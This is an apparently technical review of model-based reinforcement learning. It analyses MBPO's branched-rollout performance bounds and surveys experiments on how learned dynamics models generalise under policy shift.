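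*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines whether branched rollouts resemble the long real rollouts they replace. It models the long rollouts with a discount factor $\gamma$ and the short ones with a smaller discount factor $\beta$, which gives them a shorter expected length. It proves that the two distributions of states are similar if the current policy is close to the data-collecting policy and the model is close to the real dynamics.

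### A guarantee for full-length rollouts

To decide how far to trust a model, Janner and colleagues look for a guarantee of the form $\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - C$. Under this guarantee, a policy could still exploit the model, but its true return can fall short of its return in the model by at most a known amount $C$. If a new policy's return in the model exceeds the old policy's true return by more than $C$, the new policy must also be better in the real environment.

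Their Theorem 4.1 covers rollouts that run in the model from the start of the episode to its end:

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

As before, $\eta[\pi]$ is the true return, $\hat\eta[\pi]$ the return in the model, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\epsilon_\pi$ the policy shift. Two symbols are new:

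- $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, in absolute size, that one step can bring.
- $\epsilon_m$ is the one-step error of the model, measured as the total variation distance between the true and the predicted distribution of the next state and reward. It is an average over the states that the data-collecting policy $\pi_D$ visits at a given time, taken at the time for which this average is largest.

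The denominator has a squared term because the distance between real and modelled states can grow linearly. After $t$ steps that distance can be as large as $t\epsilon_m$, which can change the expected reward at that step by $2r_{\max}t\epsilon_m$. The discounted sum of $t$ over all steps is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 9,900 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The penalty can therefore exceed the highest possible return even when the model is good. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy shift is zero, so the agent acts exactly as it did when it collected the data. With a model error of 0.01, the penalty is $2 \times 0.01 \times 9{,}900 = 198$. The highest possible return, from a reward of 1 at every step, is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Even if the model predicts this return, the theorem guarantees only that the true return is at least −98, which adds no information because rewards cannot be negative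 and the return is therefore at least 0.

Policy shift increases the penalty even more. The proof first compares $\pi$ with $\pi_D$ in the real environment, then $\pi_D$ in the real environment with $\pi$ in the model, so the shift enters twice. Even with a perfect model, a shift of 0.01 gives a penalty of 400.

Part of this penalty comes from loose bounding. With an error of 0.01, the bound $t\epsilon_m$ on the total variation distance exceeds 1 after 100 steps, although the distance itself can never exceed 1. If we cap the bound at 1 and note that rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, the penalty in the first example falls from 198 to about 63. The guarantee is then no longer vacuous, but one that allows a loss of 63 out of a possible 100 is still of little use to an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps.

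### Adding the rollout length

Theorem 4.2 replaces full-length rollouts with branched ones. Its central quantity, $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$, is a return computed from states that arise in two stages. To reach the state at time $t$, the old policy $\pi_D$ acts in the real environment until $k$ steps before $t$, and the current policy $\pi$ then takes the last $k$ steps in the model. With $k = 0$, all the states come from the old policy and the model plays no part. As $k$ grows, the model and the current policy account for more and more of the path. With the two terms that contain powers of $\gamma$ merged into one, the theorem reads

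$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k\,(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

The first term represents off-policy error, which shrinks as rollouts get longer. The last term represents errors during the rollout and grows with each step. Despite this trade-off, Janner and colleagues note that the bound is always tightest at a rollout length of $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all.

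The reason becomes visible if we add one step to the rollout. When its length goes from $k$ to $k+1$, the first term falls by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, while the last term rises by $(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. The bracket therefore changes by

$$\frac{\epsilon_m + (2 - \gamma^k)\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

Because $\gamma^k$ is at most 1, this is positive whenever there is any model error or policy shift. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, a model error of 0.01 and a policy shift of 0.1, the first step in the model removes 20 from the penalty and adds 42.

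A more accurate model wouldn't change this conclusion, because even with $\epsilon_m = 0$, each model step adds at least twice as much to the error bound as it can remove. The theorem uses the model's error on the old policy's data, then adds $2\epsilon_\pi$ to cover any further error under the new policy. It therefore allows for a model that is right on familiar actions and completely wrong on all others, which nobody should use to try new actions.

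### The error under the current policy

Theorem 4.3 drops this worst case by assuming that we know the model's error under the current policy, $\epsilon_{m'}$. Merged in the same way, it reads

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Janner and colleagues average this error over states that $\pi_D$ visits in their main text, but over states that $\pi$ visits in the appendix proof. This report uses the appendix version because it fits the error's name and the theorem's purpose. That version is also harder to obtain, since the training data come from earlier policies.

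Janner and colleagues say only that the best $k$ is above zero when $\epsilon_{m'}$ is low enough. The exact condition follows from their formula by the same subtraction as before. One more step lowers the off-policy term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the model term by $\epsilon_{m'}/(1-\gamma)$, so it tightens the bound only while

$$\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}.$$

The first step helps if the model's error is smaller than the policy shift. Later steps help less because of discounting, and the best $k$ is the first whole number for which the inequality fails. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy shift of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, $0.99^k has to fall to one half, which gives $k = 69$. With an error of 0.09, it has to fall only to 0.9, which gives $k = 11$. Once the error reaches 0.1, the best choice is again not to use the model.

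The penalty remains far above 100, the highest possible return, so it would be a mistake to read these numbers as recommended settings. The last column of the next table gives the penalty for full-length rollouts, calculated from the lemma behind Theorem 4.1 with the same error under the current policy.

| Error under current policy | Best k | Penalty at k = 0 | Penalty at best k | Penalty for full-length rollouts |
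|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 2,000 | 658 | 198 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 2,000 | 1,690 | 990 |
| 0.09 | 11 | 2,000 | 1,989 | 1,782 |

With an error of 0.09, the best rollout length reduces the penalty by about half a percent. The last column is harder to reconcile with the theory, because full-length rollouts have a lower penalty in every row than the short ones that are supposed to be best. The same is true whenever the best rollout length under Theorem 4.3 is greater than zero.

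The cause is a simplification in the proof. At time $t$, a rollout cannot contain more than $t$ predicted steps, but the proof counts $k$ of them even near the start of an episode, where $t$ is smaller than $k$. This overcount grows with $k$ and creates the upper limit on the rollout length. If we count the smaller of $t$ and $k$ instead, the bracket becomes

$$\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi + \gamma(1-\gamma^k)\,\epsilon_{m'}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

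a weighted average of the penalties for no model and for full-length rollouts. The best length is then either zero or as long as possible. So Theorem 4.3 supports using a model whose error is small compared with the policy shift, but it doesn't support stopping after a few steps.

A better argument for stopping early is that the error of each prediction may grow over a rollout, whereas the formula treats it as constant. The first prediction of a branched rollout starts from a recorded state, but later ones start further from the data, and a full-length rollout may spend most of its steps in states that no earlier policy reached. If the error rises with distance from the data, the first few steps can be useful even when the next hundred are not. Experiments are needed to measure how steeply it rises.

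### How fast the error may grow with policy shift

Since $\epsilon_{m'}$ is hard to measure during training, Janner and colleagues approximate it with a straight line,

$$\epsilon_{m'} \approx \epsilon_m + c\,\epsilon_\pi, \qquad c = \frac{\mathrm{d}\epsilon_{m'}}{\mathrm{d}\epsilon_\pi}.$$

The slope $c$ measures how much accuracy the model loses as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, and they estimate it empirically. Inserting the line into the condition for the first step, $\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$, gives

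$$(1 - c)\,\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m .$$

This too follows from their formula, though they do not state it. If the slope is 1 or more, the left side is never positive, so the model is not worth using at any policy shift, however accurate it was on its training data. Theorem 4.2 in effect assumes a slope of 2, which is why its bound never supports using the model.

A slope below 1 is necessary but not sufficient, because the policy shift must also exceed $\epsilon_m/(1-c)$. For a training error of 0.01, this threshold is 0.02 with a slope of 0.5 and 0.1 with a slope of 0.9. Below the threshold, the old data still represent the current policy so well that replacing them with predictions does more harm than good. The errors of 0.05 and 0.09 in the earlier examples follow from the same linear relation, with a training error of 0.01, a shift of 0.1, and slopes of 0.4 and 0.8.

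Under this condition, whether to trust a learned model depends on how well it generalises. A model that has overfitted to one policy's data can have a low validation error but a steep slope, meaning that its error grows quickly as the policy changes. Once the policy has changed enough, a model with a higher validation error but a gentler slope may be better for training.

### Where the algorithm departs from the theorems

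Janner and colleagues first analyse an idealised algorithm that searches, in each round, for the policy with the highest $\hat\eta[\pi] - C$. MBPO does not compute the penalty $C$, and it replaces the complete search with a fixed number of gradient updates. The guarantee of steady improvement therefore applies only to the idealised algorithm, and MBPO does not check whether a given update satisfies it.

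The starting states differ as well. In the proof, they come from a single earlier policy and are weighted in proportion to $\gamma^t$, so states early in an episode count more. MBPO samples uniformly from its whole buffer, which contains states from many policies. Some of these policies may differ from the current one much more than the latest does, so small changes between successive policies do not guarantee that the current policy is close to the data as a whole. The synthetic dataset can also contain predictions that an older model made for an older policy.

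*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) offers a bound that fits the starting states better. It treats branched rollouts as a separate decision process with its own distribution of starting states, and compares a version that uses the real dynamics with one that uses the model's. If the agent's return improves by more than the penalty in the modelled version, it also improves in the real one. The comparison no longer has to go through an old policy, but the result holds only if the rollouts stay within a limited set of states. It also concerns the return from the branching states, and a better return from states in the buffer does not by itself guarantee a better return from the start of an episode.

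All of these bounds concern the returns of branched rollouts, which SAC never calculates. SAC splits each rollout into single transitions and updates its value function on each by bootstrapping. The target for the last transition therefore depends on the estimated value of a predicted state from which the rollout does not continue. The bounds include terms for model error and policy change, but none for error in the value estimate.

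## How well models predict after small changes in states and actions

Under the slope condition, a learned model is worth using only if its error rises more slowly than the policy shifts. But a policy shift can change the model's inputs in two ways, and the model may predict much more accurately after one kind of change than the other.

Suppose the replay buffer contains a state in which Hopper was in mid-air with its knee bent, and the policy at the time applied a knee torque of 0.2. The current policy applies 0.5 in the same state. At the first step of a branched rollout, the model therefore has to predict the result of a different action in a recorded state. The second step starts from the state the model has just predicted, which Hopper may never have reached. Every synthetic transition starts in a recorded state when rollouts last one step, but only one in 15 does when they last 15 steps.

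A model can predict the effect of a new torque well if the data contain similar torques applied in similar postures. But a predicted posture may be far from every recorded one, and then the data contain no close match for any torque applied in that posture.

### A frozen model and a changing policy

Janner and colleagues measured how a model's error rises as the policy changes. They trained a model on data from one policy, $\pi_D$, and froze it. Then they continued to optimise the policy and measured the model's loss on each intermediate policy. They repeated the test with different amounts of training data from $\pi_D$.

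The model's error rose as the policy moved away from $\pi_D$. More training data lowered the error on $\pi_D$ itself and also slowed the rise. The slope of each error curve at its starting point, where the policy is still $\pi_D$, isolates the second effect, and it fell as the training set grew.

The experiment supports Janner and colleagues' claim that one-step predictions can be reliable under policy shift. In one respect, it is a harder test than the first step of a branched rollout, because each later policy visits its own states as well as choosing its own actions. However, the measured slope can't be used in the slope condition, because that condition uses total variation distance and Janner and colleagues plotted the error against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to an action.

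The two measures grow at different rates. Take a policy that draws a single torque from a bell curve, and let the new policy move the centre of the curve without changing its width. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the model's error rises by exactly 1 for each unit of KL divergence:

| Shift of the centre, in standard deviations | Total variation | KL divergence | Rise in error per unit of total variation |
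|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 1.4 |

Doubling the total variation roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so a straight line in Janner and colleagues' plot, which uses KL divergence, would be a curve if plotted against total variation, the measure in the bound. In this example, the average slope is below 1 for the two smaller shifts and above 1 for the largest. The same model could therefore be worth using after a small policy change but not after a larger one. Janner and colleagues relate the two measures through Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. This is only an upper limit, so it is not enough to convert one slope into the other.

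The experiment also tests only policies that arise during optimisation. Another policy could have the same KL divergence from $\pi_D$ but apply torques that optimisation would never choose, and the model might predict their effects much less accurately. It is unclear from the description whether the policy kept learning from the frozen model or from real experience. If it learned from real experience, it would not have been rewarded for exploiting the model's errors, so the experiment would not test model exploitation.

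Finally, the loss measures one-step error from states that really occurred, so it says nothing about the later steps of a rollout.

### A maze that separates new actions from new states

A replay buffer already records exactly what happened, so a model has an advantage over learning directly from the buffer only if it correctly predicts transitions that the buffer lacks. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used this reasoning to test whether a model can predict what happens after untried actions and in unvisited states.

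Their simplest task is a 3-by-3 maze with the goal in the top left corner. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. All the training sets contain every transition in mazes with one wall. The test mazes have two walls, and the researchers varied how much of these mazes the agents could see. They compared an agent that learned from the recorded transitions with two agents that learned from a model's predictions, one using one-step rollouts and the other using 10-step rollouts. All three used the same Q-learning method and the same number of transitions per update. An agent failed if, in any cell of a test maze, most of its 30 runs preferred a wrong move.

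All three agents succeeded when the training data contained every transition from the two-wall mazes. The next training set contained only the moves along the path to the goal, so it included the result of the correct move from each cell on the path but not the results of the other moves. Both agents with a model still succeeded, but the agent without one failed. One-step rollouts were enough here because only the actions were new.

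In the third training set, the only two-wall data covered every action in the cell furthest from the goal. One-step rollouts from that cell could only reproduce transitions already in the data, and the agent using them failed. The agent with 10-step rollouts succeeded because its model could predict a way through cells for which it had no data in that maze. With no two-wall data, every agent failed because no rollout could start in a two-wall maze.

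Young and colleagues found that the model, an ordinary neural network with no built-in knowledge of mazes, predicted the agent's next position almost perfectly throughout the two-wall mazes. The result of a move depends only on the agent's cell and whether the next cell contains a wall, and the single-wall mazes contain examples of every such case. The value of a move depends on the whole layout, so an agent that learns values directly can easily carry over the wrong preference. For example, in the bottom middle cell of one test maze, the agent should go right, but in every single-wall maze going up is better.

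Young and colleagues also prove that an agent can learn more from the same data by learning a model than by learning a value function. Their example is in effect a task with two switches. One action flips the first switch, another flips the second, and a third changes nothing. The agent has two moves and then receives a reward of 1 if both switches are on. It knows the reward rule and that the switches do not affect each other, but it has to learn what the actions do. The six transitions in its data show each action once with both switches off and once with both on, always with two moves left.

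These six transitions determine what every action does to each switch, so the model can also predict what happens when one switch is on and the other is off. But a value function that assigns zero to every state with moves left also fits the data perfectly, because no recorded transition earns a reward and each leads to another state with a value of zero. Learning the model first rules out this value function, which is wrong because the agent can flip one switch and then the other, making the correct value 1 when both are off.

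The advantage disappears if the environment has no such structure. The proof shows that if what happens in one state gives no information about any other, the model rules out no more value functions than the data do directly. Young and colleagues confirmed this with an open grid in which each position had its own separate input. On larger grids, the model-based agent fell further behind the agent that learned from recorded data.

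The simple model outperformed the replay buffer in two larger, structured tasks once the tasks were complex enough. One used randomly generated mazes, and the other used a grid of buttons that the agent had to switch on. The model's advantage was larger after 100,000 real steps than after a million. Rollouts of 10 steps consistently beat one-step rollouts in the mazes, but the results with the buttons were mixed.

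A third task, PanFlute, shows why a high return is weak evidence of an accurate model. The agent has to activate the ends of several pipes at the same time. With nine pipes, this requires nine actions in one exact order, which a random sequence gets right about once in 390 million attempts. In some of the harder versions, agents that trained on learned models outperformed an agent that trained on the true dynamics. The true reward is zero unless every pipe end is active, but the learned models predicted some reward when most of them were. This error guided the agents toward the solution. Agents learned fastest with models that Young and colleagues had stopped training halfway, when the predicted rewards were less accurate.

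### Policies that the training data do not cover

The maze shows that a model can generalise to new actions when the rules are simple and local. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found much weaker generalisation in MuZero, an algorithm known for its play in Go, chess and Atari games. MuZero's model converts the current state into a latent one and predicts only what is relevant to the task, such as future rewards and values, rather than the next state itself.

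He and colleagues trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They started from states that the agent's current policy visits and tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other games. For each sequence, they compared the true sum of discounted rewards with the model's prediction,

$$\left|\sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i r_i - \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\gamma^i \hat r_i\right| ,$$

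where $h$ is the number of actions. They then ranked the sequences by how likely the current policy was to choose them. In all three games, the model's error was larger for less likely sequences. The pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the policy became more predictable and tried fewer alternatives.

Many of these sequences contain actions that no sensible policy would take. He and colleagues therefore also tested each saved model on the same agent's policies from other points in training, much as Janner and colleagues tested a frozen model on later policies. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps instead of 10.

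If a model underestimates the value of a better policy, planning with it won't find that policy. He and colleagues tested this by removing the learned preferences that steer MuZero's search toward familiar actions. The search still worked to some degree in Cart Pole but failed completely in the other two games. With the preferences, the search stayed closer to actions that the model predicts well, and they measured a smaller error along the sequences it tried in Cart Pole.

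These results only partly count against short rollouts. MuZero's predictions for its own policy were highly accurate over short horizons, and the errors grew with the number of steps. The planning tests used horizons of 16 to 128 steps, so compounding error probably contributed to the failures. He et al. suggest that a model trained to predict states or images could generalise better when data are scarce, because each transition gives it more information to learn from than a reward and a value. MBPO's model predicts the full next state, but it still loses accuracy as the policy changes, as MuZero's does. MuZero's model lost enough accuracy to be a poor guide to better policies.

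### Old data and the current policy

In Janner and colleagues' test, all the additional training data came from the same policy, whereas MBPO's buffer mixes data from many policies. Much of that data may come from behaviour the agent stopped long ago.

Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2022), in *Live in the Moment*, measured the one-step error of MBPO's model on half-cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged walking robot) and Ant. They tested the model on fresh data from all the policies so far, with 1,000 transitions from each, and separately on 1,000 transitions from the current policy. The error was higher on the current policy than on the whole collection, even though MBPO uses the model only to predict the results of the current policy's actions.

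One possible explanation is that the model had not had enough time to learn from the newest data. To check this, Wang and colleagues saved the model and its data at several points and continued training until the model stopped improving. The error on newly collected data hardly fell. They argue that a network of limited size loses some accuracy on the current policy because it also has to fit all the old ones. Part of the gap may arise simply because a faster robot changes its position and velocity more at each step, so the same relative error produces a larger absolute one.

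Their remedy gives more weight to data from policies that resemble the current one. For each old policy $i$, they estimate its average distance $\xi_i$ from the current policy and set its share of the training data to

$$w_i = \frac{1/\xi_i}{\sum_j 1/\xi_j} .$$

For example, if three old policies have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, their weights are about 57, 29 and 14 percent. The formula doesn't work for the current policy, whose distance is zero, so Wang and colleagues set its weight separately and ensure that no old policy receives more. They keep the old data because each policy acts for only a few steps, too few to train a model on its own.

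With these weights, the one-step error on the current policy was much lower on Hopper, half-cheetah and Walker2d. On Hopper, errors also grew more slowly along rollouts. Returns improved as well, and by more than when Wang and colleagues simply reduced the weight of data with age:

| Task | Original MBPO | Weights by age, best of four settings | Weights by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
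| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

The returns do not isolate the effect of a better model, because Wang and colleagues also used the new weights to choose the rollouts' starting states. The agent therefore practised more often in states it was likely to visit again. The error measurements are better evidence, and they show that a model can be accurate on the buffer as a whole but noticeably worse in the states the agent is likely to visit. Wang and colleagues caution that their model may generalise less well in tasks that require much exploration, because it concentrates on what the agent already does.

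### Untried actions in familiar states

None of these tests isolates the first step of a branched rollout, where the state comes from the data and only the action is new. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) tested this step in *MAD-TD*, but on the value function instead of the dynamics model. They trained a model-free agent to make a simulated dog walk and held out 5 percent of the transitions. At regular intervals, they reset the simulator to each held-out state, let the current policy choose an action, and observed what happened.

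The value function's error was lowest on its training data, higher on the held-out transitions, and highest after the current policy's actions. The held-out transitions and the policy's actions start from the same states, so the last increase comes from the change in actions. This increase is a serious weakness because bootstrapping uses the values of these actions as targets. The value function also overestimated returns, and more updates per real step made the overestimation worse.

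Voelcker and colleagues then added a model and used its one-step predictions to replace 5 percent of the real transitions in each training batch. The predictions started from the same states and used the current policy's actions. This closed the gap between the held-out transitions and the current policy's actions, and the early overestimation disappeared. As the number of updates increased, the dog's performance improved or stayed level with the synthetic data, but stagnated or declined without it.

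The smaller gap is better evidence that the model predicts well than the higher returns are, because the simulator supplied the true outcome of each action in the test. If the model had predicted those outcomes badly, the value function would have learned the wrong values and its error would have been large. Performance fell steadily as Voelcker and colleagues made the network smaller, and with fewer than 64 units per layer the synthetic data made performance worse. But they did not measure the model's error directly, and the real transitions in each batch may have compensated for some bad predictions.

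In a further test, the synthetic data came from random actions, and performance dropped almost to the level without synthetic data. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the agent needs data on the actions it would choose. The model may also have predicted the outcomes of random actions less accurately, since a policy that has learned to walk rarely applies such torques. Their result does not distinguish between these explanations.

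They expect a model to generalise to new actions better than a value function because the policy constantly searches for actions with high estimated values, and so finds the overestimated ones. They argue that the model's errors are independent of this search. That is plausible when synthetic data make up 5 percent of a batch, but less so for MBPO, where they make up about 95 percent, because a value function trained almost entirely on the model's data will also learn the model's errors, which the policy will then exploit.

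### Why more data may not reveal what an action does

Janner and colleagues found that more data made the model's error rise more slowly. More data may not have this effect if it always pairs the same actions with the same states.

Imagine a delivery robot that brakes only near obstacles, where the floor also happens to be rough. In each time step, the rough floor slows the robot by 0.2 metres per second and the brake by another 0.8. The robot never brakes on smooth floor and never crosses rough floor without braking. A simple model tries to explain its loss of speed as

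$$\text{slowdown} = \alpha \times \text{rough} + \beta \times \text{brake},$$

where "rough" and "brake" are each 1 or 0. In the data they are always both 1 or both 0. The robot slows by 1 metre per second in the first case and not at all in the second, so any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1 fit perfectly. A million more transitions of the same kind would not narrow the choice.

A model with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ would have no error on any validation set from the same policy, but would predict that braking on smooth floor has no effect. In practice, training usually produces values in between. Gradient descent changes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same amount at every step because their inputs are identical, so if both start near zero, both end near 0.5. The model then predicts that braking on smooth floor slows the robot by 0.5 instead of 0.8. Ensemble disagreement would not reveal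 this error, because networks that all start near zero make the same mistake.

The error appears as soon as a new policy brakes on the smooth floor, because the training data include the smooth floor and braking but not the two together. In the maze, by contrast, the data from single-wall mazes included the result of each move both with and without a wall in the way.

One remedy is to give rare combinations of state and action more weight in training. If the old policy chose an action once in every 1,000 visits to a state and the new policy chooses it half the time, each recorded example would have to count 500 times. The estimate then depends on very few transitions, and weighting cannot help if the old policy never chose the action in that state.

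Varying the actions solves this problem. If the robot brakes at random in 1 percent of its steps on smooth floor, 10,000 such steps contain about 100 examples of the missing combination, enough to determine $\beta$. SAC's bonus for randomness is meant to aid exploration, but it also helps the model by making the policy try a range of torques in similar postures. The data then show the effects of different torques, not just what usually happens in each posture.

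### Which changes count as small

A change in an action is small if the data already contain similar actions in similar states. Suppose the old policy drew torques from a bell curve. If the new policy moves the centre by half a standard deviation, about 7 percent of its torques lie more than two standard deviations from the old centre, compared with 5 percent before, so most are still similar to those in the data. If it moves the centre by three standard deviations, the share is 84 percent. The standard deviation shrinks as training makes a policy less random, so the same change in torque then takes the model further from its data.

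The total variation distance also grows with the number of joints. Shifting one torque by a quarter of a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.1. Shifting every torque by the same amount gives 0.17 for Hopper, which has three, and 0.39 for Humanoid, which has 17. A policy change that is small at each joint can therefore be large for the whole robot.

The size of a change in state is, on its own, a poor guide to how well a model will predict. Moving Hopper's foot by a millimetre makes little difference in mid-air, but near the ground it can determine whether the foot makes contact, which makes the forces in the next step very different. Adding a second wall produced a maze that was not in the training data of Young and colleagues' model, but the model still predicted the moves correctly because each one followed a rule it had already learned.

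All of these experiments took place in simulators or games with little or no randomness. They best support trusting one-step predictions when an agent varies its actions, changes its policy gradually and keeps refitting its model to new data. Like the delivery robot, an agent with a fixed dataset from a single, predictable policy may not learn what an untried action does, however many transitions it trains on, and it cannot try the action to find out.

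MBPO falls between these cases. It updates the policy 5,000 to 10,000 times between refits of its model. Refitting on fresh data then corrects the model's predictions in the states the agent currently visits, but not necessarily in the older states from which MBPO also starts rollouts. In those older states, the current policy may choose torques very different from the recorded ones, and the new data do little to show whether the model predicts their effects correctly.

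## What short rollouts achieved on the Gym tasks

MBPO became well known in 2019 because it needed far less real experience than competing algorithms. Janner and colleagues tested it on MuJoCo tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. They kept the standard episode length of 1,000 steps and averaged their results over five trials.

"When to Trust Your Model" compared MBPO with five other algorithms. SAC and PPO were model-free, and the other three used learned models. PETS is the planner by Chua and colleagues, STEVE uses short rollouts to improve value estimates, and SLBO trains its policy on rollouts from the start of an episode.

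On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on Hopper and 40 minutes on Walker2d. It learned faster than the other model-based algorithms, and its final performance was similar to that of the best model-free ones.

The tenfold saving on Ant does not prove that the model's predictions were responsible, because MBPO also makes 20 to 40 updates per real step, while standard SAC makes one. MBPO also differs from the other model-based algorithms in much besides rollout length. Janner and colleagues therefore changed individual parts of MBPO and tested the changes on Hopper.

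### Changing one part at a time

One test removed the model and trained SAC on real transitions alone, with as many updates per step as MBPO. The extra updates sped up learning only slightly, so at least on Hopper, training more often on real data did not make up for the missing synthetic data.

"When to Trust Your Model" compared different rollout lengths for MBPO on Hopper. A schedule that increased the length from 1 to 15 steps during training gave the best results, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. A one-step rollout never feeds a prediction back into the model, so much of MBPO's advantage did not depend on chained predictions. Rollouts of 200 steps performed worse than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

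*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some reason to doubt Janner and colleagues' description of their model as accurate enough for 200 steps. It shows MBPO's Hopper rollouts spreading widely in one state coordinate over up to 100 steps. The spread doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong, because a partly random policy also produces different trajectories in the real simulator.

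The comparison of rollout lengths may also have changed the amount of synthetic data. Extending MBPO's rollouts from 1 step to 200 produces 200 times as much unless the number of rollouts falls, and Janner and colleagues do not mention reducing that number.

### Did the policy exploit the model?

An agent can learn quickly and still exploit its model to some extent, so Janner and colleagues tested for exploitation directly. They compared a trained Hopper policy's cumulative return in the real simulator with its return in repeated model rollouts. The two returns were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They conclude that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

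The correlation is weak evidence for this. A hopping robot collects reward at almost every step, so its cumulative return keeps rising in both the simulator and the model. If it earned 3 points per step in the simulator and 6 in the model, the two returns would be perfectly correlated even though the model predicted twice the real return.

The underestimation is more informative because exploitation normally makes the predicted return too high, as in VizDoom and Swimmer. A predicted return below the real one suggests that the policy did not rely heavily on model errors that inflate the prediction.

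But the test compared returns over long stretches of behaviour, while the policy trained on rollouts of at most 15 steps. Suppose the real robot earns 3 points per step for 1,000 steps, a return of 3,000. If the model predicts 3.3 points per step but compounding errors make the simulated robot fall after 700 steps, the predicted return is only 2,310. The model then underestimates the return of the whole episode, although it overestimates the rewards in the short rollouts used to train the policy.

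The timing of the test matters too. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the model's error on the policy that collected the data, $\pi$, from its error on the newly optimised policy, $\pi'$:

$$\eta[\pi'] - \eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi'] - \hat\eta[\pi] - \big|\eta[\pi'] - \hat\eta[\pi']\big| - \big|\eta[\pi] - \hat\eta[\pi]\big| .$$

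If the model predicts an improvement of 300 points, with an error of 200 on the new policy and 50 on the old one, the formula guarantees a real improvement of only 50.

Exploitation increases the model's error on the new policy and is easiest to see before the model has trained on data from that policy. Because MBPO refits its model so often, by the end of training the model has probably trained on data from many policies almost identical to the one tested. Its predictions may therefore have been accurate because real experience had already corrected the errors that earlier policies exploited.

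Besides short rollouts, MBPO also had protection from the ensemble, fresh data, real starting states and the hand-written rule for falls. Kurutach and colleagues had already reduced exploitation with an ensemble while using rollouts as long as the task. Janner and colleagues report no equivalent test for the versions with rollouts of 200 or 500 steps, so we can't tell whether the policies from those versions exploited the model more. The evidence supports the claim that MBPO as a whole led to little exploitation on these tasks, but it doesn't establish how much of this was due to short rollouts.

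### Isolating rollout length

An experiment to isolate the effect of rollout length would have to hold everything else constant, including the ensemble, the refitting schedule, the starting states, the number of updates and the amount of synthetic data. For example, 400 transitions could come from 400 rollouts of one step, 40 of ten steps or 2 of 200 steps. After each round of optimisation, the researchers would compare the new policy's predicted and real returns from the same starting states, before refitting the model. If the model overestimated returns by more as rollouts got longer, short rollouts would limit exploitation. Repeating the test with a single network and no refitting would show whether short rollouts still work without those other protections.

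Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, used a similar design a year before MBPO. They trained agents on six Atari games with a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network as the value function. After every real step, the agent made about 100 predictions, split into 100 rollouts of one step, 33 of three, 10 of ten, 2 of fifty or 1 of 100. Rollouts started from states sampled from the agent's 10,000 most recent real states, and the number of updates was the same for every rollout length.

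Holland and colleagues first used a copy of the game emulator as a perfect model. One-step rollouts gave the worst average results over 30 runs in every game. In five of the six games, they were hardly better than a DQN agent that performed the same number of updates on real data alone. Longer rollouts did much better and approached the performance of an agent with 100 times as much real experience.

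A perfect model has no errors to exploit, so this experiment measures what an agent gives up by keeping its rollouts short. One step from a recorded state rarely reaches an unfamiliar one, and Holland and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits mainly from unfamiliar experience.

Holland and colleagues then replaced the emulator with a neural network trained in advance on recordings of a skilled agent. Rollouts longer than one step still helped most, even though the model was imperfect. However, the recordings probably covered situations that the learning agent would reach only later, which made the model more reliable than one trained on the agent's own early experience. They measured scores in the real games but didn't compare them to predicted returns, so their results show which rollouts were most useful, but not how much the agent exploited the model.

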